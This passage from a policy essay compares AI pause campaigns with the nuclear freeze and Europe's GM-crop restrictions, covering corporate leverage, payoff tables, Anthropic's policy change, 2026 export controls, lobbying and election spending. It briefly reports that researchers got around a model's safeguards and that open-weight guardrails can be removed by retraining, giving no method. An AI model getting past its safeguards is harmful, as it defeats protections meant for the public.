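The boycott probably wasn't the main cause. *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi* (Kramer, 1992) explained the sale to investors without mentioning the boycott. Welch wanted GE to be first or second in every market it stayed in, and a GE spokesman acknowledged that the decision had to do with the defence industry's prospects, which were poor after the Cold War. The division also made satellites, radar and sonar, and employed 37,000 people, so selling it would have been a disproportionate response to pressure from some hospitals. Mulvey replies that analysts expected GE to win a growing share of the shrinking market, so the company must have had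 another reason to leave. This is a fair point, and companies, like presidents, seldom credit protesters. GE already had good reasons to sell, and the boycott may well have made the sale more attractive.

Even if INFACT deserves all the credit, the sale did not reduce the number of weapons, because the government just had a different supplier. Burch (1993), in *General Electric on parole*, celebrated the victory but noted that Martin Marietta had taken over the work. GE stayed out of the business and said that it made neither nuclear weapons nor parts for them (GE, 2020).

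Giving up frontier AI would be harder for AI companies than giving up nuclear weapons was for GE. By Mulvey's figures, nuclear weapons brought in about 11 per cent of GE's revenue when the boycott began and about 4 per cent shortly before the sale, so GE could carry on without them. Anthropic and OpenAI have little to sell except AI. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is more like GE because it has other large businesses to protect. But if any one of these companies gave up frontier AI, its competitors would readily take its customers.

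### What can move a company

Customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over large corporations than researchers do, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Employees of AI companies are hard to replace, and they know things that outsiders don't. They can refuse a project, resign or warn the public. But their bargaining power has limits, and the 1,171 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) addressed their request to the US government.

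Customers can leave quickly, and the large ones matter most, as the hospitals did for GE. A company that has just given hundreds of thousands of employees access to Claude can press Anthropic harder than someone with a monthly subscription can. *Assessing the Efficacy of Consumer Boycotts of U.S. Target Firms* (2019), a study of 125 American boycotts between 1978 and 2017, found that on average they reduced the wealth of the target's shareholders. But a lower share price may not change a company's policy, and customers who leave one AI company usually go to another.

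Investors can question executives and vote at shareholder meetings, but they mostly want growth. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, which it could do better as a private company. If he is right, going public could make a company harder to slow down.

Courts, unlike the others, can give a company an order it must obey. A plaintiff normally has to show an injury and a law that the company broke, so lawsuits work better for people whom AI has already harmed than for people who fear a future catastrophe.

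Reputation has produced the clearest results so far. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, partly hoping that others would copy it. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, also says the companies' frameworks provided a foundation for these laws. This is a good reason to press companies even if one ultimately wants legislation, because lawmakers find it easier to require what the leading companies already do.

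### What can move an industry

A government can bind all the companies in its territory at once. Legislation is the most secure way to do this, because a later government has to repeal it in public, but passing it takes a majority and usually years. Licensing would let officials stop a dangerous model before anyone trains or releases it, but in the United States it needs a legal basis. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute.

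Export controls are faster, since the law authorising them already exists. But they are a clumsy way to make AI safe, because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and a model can be just as dangerous when an American uses it.

The government can also set conditions on what it buys. Purchasing decisions gave campaigns against particular nuclear weapons great leverage because the government was the only buyer. Any MX missile that Congress refused to fund was not built. AI companies would like government contracts, but they can sell to everyone else. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA describes AI as largely a business competition among dozens of private actors, in which revenue and market share are the best measures of success. Government purchasing can therefore influence how an AI company behaves, but it cannot stop the companies from racing each other.

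### Why companies offer to pause only together

In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. One demand at such protests is that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does. A simple example shows why a company might agree to this and still never pause.

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or continue. The numbers below are invented. A higher number means a better result for the company, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

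| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A continues | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

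Each company can sincerely say that it would prefer a joint pause to a race, because it would get 3 from the pause and 1 from the race. It won't promise to pause alone, because that could leave it with nothing. Promising to pause only if the other company does avoids this risk, but each company would still be tempted to cheat once the other had stopped.

Now suppose that a government fines any company that continues, and that the fine costs it 3 points.

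| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A continues | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

Pausing is now better for A whatever B does, since 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −2. The government has taken away the reward for continuing without making either company more virtuous, and any fine above 2 points would be enough to do this. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to be more than 4 points, because a company would expect to pay it only half the time.

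The example may be too pessimistic about the companies. If executives think an uncontrolled race could kill everyone, being the only one to continue should not look very attractive. If the 5 in the first table is changed to 2, A prefers to pause when B pauses but still prefers to continue when B continues. A's only reason to continue is then the fear that B will. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, so a reliable way for the companies to check on each other could be enough without any fine. Campaigners need to know which situation they face, because an executive who is tempted to cheat needs a penalty, while one who only fears being cheated needs evidence of what the others are doing.

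### Anthropic withdraws a promise

With its original policy, Anthropic tried to do better than the first table predicts. It committed to pausing development and deployment, whatever its competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy describes a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest moved on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that test results were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that some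 of the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, and Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in.

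Some critics saw a broken promise rather than a collective action problem. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. An Anthropic executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition may have made the promise too hard to keep, but Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. Either way, a voluntary promise is weakest when competition is fiercest, which is also when campaigners would most need the company to keep it.

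### The government withdraws two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

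A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

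The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) denies this and says that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and agreed to cooperate more closely on testing. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted, and had said that this should not become the long-term default.

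Critics with quite different politics concluded that the voluntary system was not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary preapproval in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* added that officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

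These events are the best evidence that pressing governments can work. The administration took a frontier model away from all its users three days after release. No protest outside a company's office has come close to achieving that. The administration acted ten days after Trump signed an order promising not to require licences, so the lack of a licensing law was less of an obstacle than it seemed.

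But campaigners for a pause did not get what they wanted. The government was worried about hacking and restricted access to two finished models, without limiting the training of the next ones. Officials acted quickly because they didn't have to explain themselves in advance, and they reversed the decision just as quickly. The government can use this kind of power to protect the public or to punish a company the president dislikes, or it can leave the power unused for years. Campaigners should want public rules that apply to every developer, which Anthropic also asked for after the controls ended.

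### The executives ask for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had endorsed the idea. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that the four had rarely agreed on anything, and that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal.

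David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they did not, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to their advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

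The payoff table shows why the dare is a poor test. An executive who wants to slow down but fears losing to a competitor will ask for a rule that binds everyone and won't pause alone. A cynical executive who wants to keep newcomers out will do the same. We can learn more from their proposals, because a rule aimed at capture would fall mostly on smaller companies, while a sincere one would burden the leaders most. We can also check whether they do what they can alone without losing ground, such as letting independent evaluators in. Sacks does have a point about any company with a clear lead, since it could slow down for a while without falling behind. Anthropic has promised to do so in that situation.

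In November Amodei set out principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Campaigners for a pause still seriously disagree with him. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) quotes his view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating with China.

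The executives are therefore useful allies for a campaign for binding rules, but they are unreliable judges of what those rules should be. Their support makes it much harder for a politician to argue that regulation would destroy the industry. It also lets officials adopt the mildest version of the rules and tell the public that they have dealt with the problem, much as arms talks made the freeze seem less urgent.

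### Are companies easier to restrain than states?

Some people find the private ownership of AI reassuring. No authority could have fined the United States or the Soviet Union for building missiles, so each had to consent to every limit. But a company has to obey the law of the country it works in. This gives AI campaigners an advantage that the nuclear movement lacked, and the events of June show that the advantage is real.

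The advantage depends on a government that wants to use it. In his order, Trump praises American companies for their innovation and promises to continue the country's "global AI dominance". A government with that goal may regulate cyberattacks and still want its companies to build superintelligence first. The companies can also spend heavily to influence the people who would regulate them. Nuclear contractors lobbied too, but the government was their main customer and could stop the work by not paying for it.

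Private ownership also adds a step, because a president who agreed to an AI pause would still need legal power over the companies. Pressure on the companies can make this step easier by getting them to accept outside inspection, support a particular bill or stop opposing one, none of which requires them to drop out of the race. Asking one company to stop developing frontier AI for good is much less promising, as the GE boycott suggests.

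The biggest weakness of the argument is that a state can regulate only the companies within its reach. Amodei accepts that the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. If the United States and China replace companies A and B in the first table, nobody can impose the fine, again. The Chinese government can restrain Chinese companies, but American and European campaigners have very little influence over it. They have to persuade their own governments to negotiate with China, as the freeze movement pressed the US government to negotiate with the Soviet Union.

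## Reckoning with a technology that people use and investors pay for

Nobody outside a government had any use for a nuclear warhead. Building warheads gave people jobs, and perhaps safety if deterrence worked, but no household would have noticed if the next thousand were never built. Freeze supporters could therefore argue that stopping would save money. In her 1980 call for a freeze, Randall Forsberg estimated that the United States and the Soviet Union would each save about $100 billion over the decade, and she asked the government to help weapons factories convert to civilian work.

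Campaigners for an AI pause can't offer taxpayers large savings, because private investors pay for most AI development. They also want to limit a technology that more than a billion people use.

### What a halt would cost

Some of AI's benefits would survive a limit on the most capable general-purpose models because they come from specialised systems. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The company's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers look for drugs.

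General-purpose models do valuable work too. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying a single operating system kernel once took experts 20 person-years. Under a pause, people could keep using today's Claude but would have to wait for any benefits of the next model.

Keeping today's models would reassure users more than investors, who are paying for the next ones. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items (The Next Web, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion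 in its latest quarter, double that of a year earlier (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*).

Much of the money invested in AI is borrowed. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. A finance minister might well conclude that a sudden halt to AI development would set off the crash the Bank feared, though the Bank was not arguing against regulation. Opponents of a pause can tell voters that it would shrink their pensions, an argument nobody could plausibly have made against cancelling the MX missile.

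Campaigners can reply that a bubble may burst even if they do nothing, and that existing data centres could keep running existing models. This reply is stronger for a limit that governments announce in advance and phase in than for an overnight ban.

### One model for the chemist and the poisoner

Governments could offer other countries nuclear power without offering them the bomb. Klyman and Piliero describe American arrangements in which nearly 50 countries receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. The separation between power and weapons was never perfect, but it allowed governments to promote one while restricting the other.

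The same AI model weights can help both a chemist and a poisoner. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions. Dasdan rates nuclear technology as having "limited separability" and AI as "inseparable", and argues that this makes restraint harder. The economic incentive to build nuclear weapons was weak, so governments mainly had to settle a military rivalry. With AI, commercial competition would drive development even if governments settled the military rivalry, and armies would still want better models even if companies agreed to slow down. The ratings are one author's judgement, but the commercial and military motives clearly reinforce each other.

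Companies try to separate uses by controlling access, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 to the public and reserved Mythos 5 for cyber defenders. This works only while the company keeps control of the weights and its safeguards hold. Klyman and Piliero point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can cheaply remove the guardrails with further training.

Campaigners who fear loss of control need to separate today's models from more dangerous future ones. They don't have to sort good uses from bad ones, since a system that nobody can correct is dangerous whatever its users wanted from it. They therefore have good reason to seek limits on only the most dangerous work and to say plainly that existing tools may stay. But this narrower demand offers less to possible allies. For example, a ban on superintelligence wouldn't bring back the work an illustrator has lost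 to today's image generators.

### Contractors and AI companies in Washington

Weapons makers had a lot of business to lose from arms control, and they fought to keep it. Rockwell spread the work on the B-1 nuclear bomber among suppliers in 48 states, so most members of Congress had constituents who depended on it. President Carter cancelled the bomber in 1977, and President Reagan revived it in 1981. The American defence industry still spends well over $100 million a year on federal lobbying.

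AI companies have not overtaken it. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined total for that half-year. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter. At that rate they would spend $80 million in a year across all the subjects they lobby on.

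These totals matter less than what the lobbyists need from Congress. Congress could stop a nuclear weapon by refusing to pay for it, but AI companies can carry on if Congress does nothing, and blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one. The one important exception is that much of the industry wants a federal law to override state AI laws, and on that question delay helps the industry's opponents.

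### Money and results in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors have put far more money into elections than into lobbying. By September 2026 they had given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and dark money groups don't disclose their donors.

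The industry was divided, however. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs from two rival networks spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. The nuclear freeze movement had no comparable backer among the weapons makers. But Public First is not campaigning for a pause, so people who want one can't count on its money.

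The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's safety law for frontier AI and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose Bores and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. On either count, the networks spent more than 35 times as much on this primary as PauseAI had spent in three years. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

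After the primaries the networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and observers told Sledge that the PACs had realised how unpopular AI was. Their results in close races were mixed. The table draws on Stan and on White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
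|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
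| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that most Republicans in close races lost, whichever network had supported them, so it would be a mistake to read the results as a vote for AI regulation. Cryptocurrency companies supplied most of the $250 million in White's title.

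Still, the industry's money bought much less than campaigners had feared. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money may yet buy some influence, because the networks gave most of their general election money to candidates in safe seats, who will now be voting on AI bills. White has described these donations as a way to buy or reward loyalty. Leading the Future also has just over $20 million left.

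### Voters against data centres

The same voters were much clearer about data centres, opposing them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In an NBC News exit poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a survey from about 2023, fewer than 0.5 per cent of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. That question was quite different from the exit poll's, but AI now seems to influence many people's votes.

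Voters' main concerns about data centres were money and local control, not superintelligence. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs and local control. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes anger in Texas at a tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso said rural voters had noticed that the politicians closing their schools were "also giving billions to data centers". AI campaigners can use the freeze movement's argument about public money against such tax exemptions.

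This opposition could slow AI development considerably. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. But many voters who don't want a data centre nearby may be happy to use the models that run in one. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned for a moratorium that would end once the state had passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. A company that obeyed those laws could then train any model it liked. Pause campaigners have good reason to work with these voters, but those who joined because of their electricity bills may leave if a company offers to pay them.

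### How Europe turned against genetically modified crops

European campaigners restrained genetically modified (GM) crops, a profitable technology, without a disaster to help them. Their campaign is a closer precedent for AI advocacy than anything in nuclear history. Charlie Harrison, whose estimates for the nuclear freeze were cited earlier, studied this case in more depth.

In the mid-1980s, most Europeans didn't know what genetic modification (GM) was. Sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Monsanto, one of the largest producers, was worth more than $25 billion and spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998.

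Public opinion turned against GM food quickly after 1996. Britain was in the middle of the "mad cow" crisis, in which people had caught a fatal brain disease from beef, when the first shipments of GM crops arrived. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither mad cow disease nor cloning had anything to do with GM food, but activists were already organising and newspapers became hostile. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece.

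Campaigners then put pressure on supermarkets and national governments. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, removed GM ingredients from its products in March 1998, and other large European chains had followed by the spring of 1999. Green parties in governing coalitions helped bring about bans in several countries on crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five of these countries refused to approve any more, which began an unofficial moratorium that lasted for years. By 2018 European farmers were growing GM crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

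Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. Among the cases where protesters faced a powerful industry, only some British climate policies have a larger estimated effect. Harrison based the history on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, so it deserves more weight than the quick nuclear estimates. The percentage is still a personal judgement, and Harrison spent only about ten more hours on what the case means for AI. Harrison's beliefs about protest may also have influenced the choice of cases, since the search was for technologies that people had managed to restrain.

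### What shoppers had to lose

European shoppers gave up almost nothing by refusing GM food, because it was only slightly cheaper to produce and ordinary food was on the same shelf. The public was much more supportive when scientists used similar genetic techniques to make medicines, which helped patients directly. For AI campaigners, this is the most useful finding from the GM case, because it suggests that people judge a technology largely by what it does for them. Many people would see a chatbot that helps with their work as more like those medicines than like GM food.

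Harrison replies that a limit on future models would not take away anyone's current ones, and cites a poll in which people who used AI more were also more worried about it. Both are good points, and users can want a tool and still want its makers to slow down. But current models soon look old, and a ten-year pause would feel like a much bigger loss than a six-month one.

European governments also risked little by banning GM crops. A country without GM maize was no weaker than its neighbours, so it could ban the crop without a treaty. AI has greater military value, so a government that restricts it alone may fear falling behind.

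The lesson about many points of entry applies to AI better than Harrison expected. In 2023 Harrison doubted that American states would compete to regulate AI more strictly, because companies could move to Texas. Three years later Texas elected a governor who had campaigned for a data centre moratorium. Companies can serve a model from anywhere, but each data centre needs land, water, power and a permit. Local opponents can refuse these, as the five European governments refused their approval, although companies can look for a more welcoming state or country.

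AI campaigners also face a richer opponent, although in 2023 Harrison thought the biotechnology lobby had been stronger than the AI lobby. AI developers and investors gave $180 million to political groups for a single election. American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, which is more than $180 million in today's money.

AI advocates would be unwise to copy the sabotage used against GM crops. Activists destroyed crops in field trials, which made the trials more expensive to guard, and the number of European trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison advises against sabotaging AI chips or data centres. Sabotage would drive away supporters and give governments an excuse for a crackdown, and few people would object to the arrests.

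### Where money makes the industry vulnerable

Campaigners also have more people to press when companies depend on customers and lenders. The Air Force did not need a lender or an insurer for the American nuclear arsenal.

Lenders may be the most important of these. The spending boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web, meaning they are spending more than their businesses bring in. A bank that expects a local vote to leave a data centre half-built will charge more for a loan or refuse it. Campaigners can therefore slow construction by making its future uncertain, even before a law passes.

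Large buyers can do what the European supermarkets did. A hospital group or a bank could require independent safety tests before buying a model. Harrison doubts that such campaigns could stop AI development, because the companies were losing money anyway, AI is part of too many products to boycott, and many people use it for free. The first reason is weaker now that so much borrowing depends on future profits. The others still hold, so buyers are more likely to improve a company's safety practices than to end its research.

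Insurers and courts can make a company pay for the risks it takes. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage that a reactor accident might cause, and American utilities were unwilling to build reactors on those terms. The government wanted reactors, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the companies' liability. If AI campaigners win strict liability, the industry will probably ask for a similar cap.

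Even uncapped liability gives developers a strong reason to prevent a fraud or a faulty diagnosis, but a much weaker one to prevent a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed what they could pay.

### What delay withholds

The campaign against GM crops is also a warning that campaigners can win and be wrong, in which case the public loses the benefits of a technology without gaining any safety. One reader told Harrison that nearly everyone with technical knowledge of the subject thinks Europe's restrictions were a mistake. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated GM crops and that scientists consider them safe.

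A rough calculation shows how the disagreement over AI depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose more advanced AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of all deaths in the world. Delaying it by one year would then result in 10 million more deaths. But if the delay also lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by more than 0.125 percentage points (10 million divided by 8 billion), it would be expected to save more lives than were lost.

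People who think the danger is large will find this test easy to pass. Those who expect AI to remain under control by ordinary means will say a delay would barely reduce the risk, and to them the 10 million deaths would be the result of a mistake. Others think a pause could increase the danger by letting a more careless developer take the lead. Neither side can settle the argument by pointing to the benefits alone, because the answer depends so much on how far a delay would reduce the risk. But campaigners who leave out the 10 million deaths are hiding a real harm, and people with incurable diseases will notice.

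### Signs that a campaign has underrated the benefits

Polls are a useful measure of support for a pause if they mention what people would give up. In April 2023, YouGov found that 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In July, 61 per cent did. Six months is a short wait, so a campaign that wants a pause of several years should ask people whether they would still support it if it delayed new medicines or reduced the value of their pensions. If support falls sharply, the campaign has been relying on people not to think about these effects.

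When doctors, teachers or disabled people who support a campaign's aims keep asking it to exempt the tools they use, the campaign is probably trying to restrict the wrong things. Evasion suggests the same problem. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that hides a user's location rose by 400 per cent. People will accept limits on what a company may train next far more readily than the loss of a tool they already use.

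Organisers can also ask their spokespeople to name three things the public would lose under a pause. Anyone who can't will do badly in a debate with a cancer researcher. If the losses sound too great, the campaign should change its demands before its slogans.

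## Writing a demand as clear as the nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign had one demand, which fitted on a ballot paper and made sense to people who knew nothing about missiles. No AI campaign has found one as good, partly because a missile is easier to define than a dangerous AI model. But the freeze demand was also less precise than it sounded, and its opponents took advantage of that.

### How the campaign found its wording

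In 1979, American peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner, Randall Forsberg told a meeting of activists that if they instead asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". That December she began drafting the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", in which she proposed a "mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The freeze would also cover missiles and any new planes built mainly for nuclear bombing.

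According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, the United States had already proposed a partial freeze in 1964, but the Soviet Union refused because it would have been left with the smaller arsenal. By 1980 the two arsenals were close enough in size for Forsberg to argue that neither side would lose by stopping.

Voters in western Massachusetts approved a freeze in November 1980, after a campaign by two local peace groups. In March 1981 a national conference of peace groups made the freeze their common strategy. A year later Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution, and two congressmen introduced the same text in the House. In an April 1982 poll, 74 per cent of Americans supported a verifiable freeze by both countries and 18 per cent opposed it. The June rally in Central Park was the largest political demonstration in American history, according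 to The Nation's *We must continue fighting for the impossible*. In November, versions of the freeze passed on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where they appeared.

The wording was only one reason for this success. The National Academies also mention the Reagan administration's early talk of surviving a nuclear war, its large military budget and its delay in starting arms talks. Better wording can help an AI movement grow when events alarm people, but it won't create one by itself.

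### What Congress did to the freeze

The Kennedy-Hatfield resolution called on the two superpowers to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze, which left the hardest questions open. Opponents of the resolution, led by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, soon proposed a freeze that would begin only after both sides had come down to equal, much lower levels. President Reagan, who said the Soviet Union was ahead, supported this version. Members of Congress could now vote for both a freeze and new missiles. In August 1982 the House rejected the campaign's version by 204 votes to 202 and passed one that put reductions first.

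The House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 on 4 May 1983, after opponents had loaded it with amendments. One required American negotiators to maintain the country's ability to preserve freedom. Another protected research and improvements that would keep American forces from falling behind. A third would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Both sides claimed victory. The resolution had no legal force, and that October the Senate set aside Kennedy's version by 58 votes to 40.

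In December 1983 the campaign decided to make its demand more exact. It wanted Congress to stop funding nuclear warhead tests and the testing and deployment of new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. The campaign lost supporters in Congress because members could no longer support the freeze and also vote for the MX missile, as some had done. Those members' support had not slowed the arms race, so the campaign could do without it.

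### What a freeze would have covered

The campaign never issued an authoritative list of what a freeze would forbid. Forsberg published her own in *Scientific American* in November 1982. Under her list, both countries would stop making fissile material for weapons and stop testing and assembling warheads. They would also stop testing, producing or deploying nuclear missiles and new nuclear bombers. They could maintain the weapons they had until they agreed to remove them.

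Maintenance was hard to define, because a country might replace a worn-out guidance computer with a better one and call it a repair. Hydrogen bombs contain tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, so a complete halt to making nuclear materials would gradually have disabled existing warheads. Freeze supporters were willing to let some reactors keep running under safeguards to replace the lost tritium.

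Many aircraft could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs. Forsberg's call would have allowed new aircraft that could carry only ordinary bombs, but this restriction would have been difficult to check. Other supporters suggested allowing old aircraft to be replaced one for one, or leaving aircraft out of the freeze and controlling only the warheads.

Critics also pointed out that a freeze would stop the United States from improving its bombers while the Soviet Union kept improving the defences that could shoot them down. The House tried to fix this by including air defences in its resolution, but that would have made a treaty harder to negotiate and verify.

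Supporters of the freeze had a good general reply to critics who complained about complexity. A rule that stops nearly everything is easier to write than a partial limit, which requires negotiators to define every permitted activity carefully. Critics answered that earlier talks on missiles and testing had dragged on for years. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the freeze "a false answer to the very real problems of nuclear weapons". Some arms control experts doubted that anyone could negotiate a freeze but endorsed the proposal because it pressured Reagan to resume talks.

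The freeze was therefore much simpler as a slogan than as a treaty. Its main prohibitions were still clear, since a nuclear test or a new missile would have violated it whatever the experts decided about tritium.

AI campaigners can't easily copy the supporters' reply. People want to keep using today's models, so an AI agreement has to permit a lot, and its negotiators will have to write the careful definitions that Forsberg hoped to avoid.

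### Four tests of a demand

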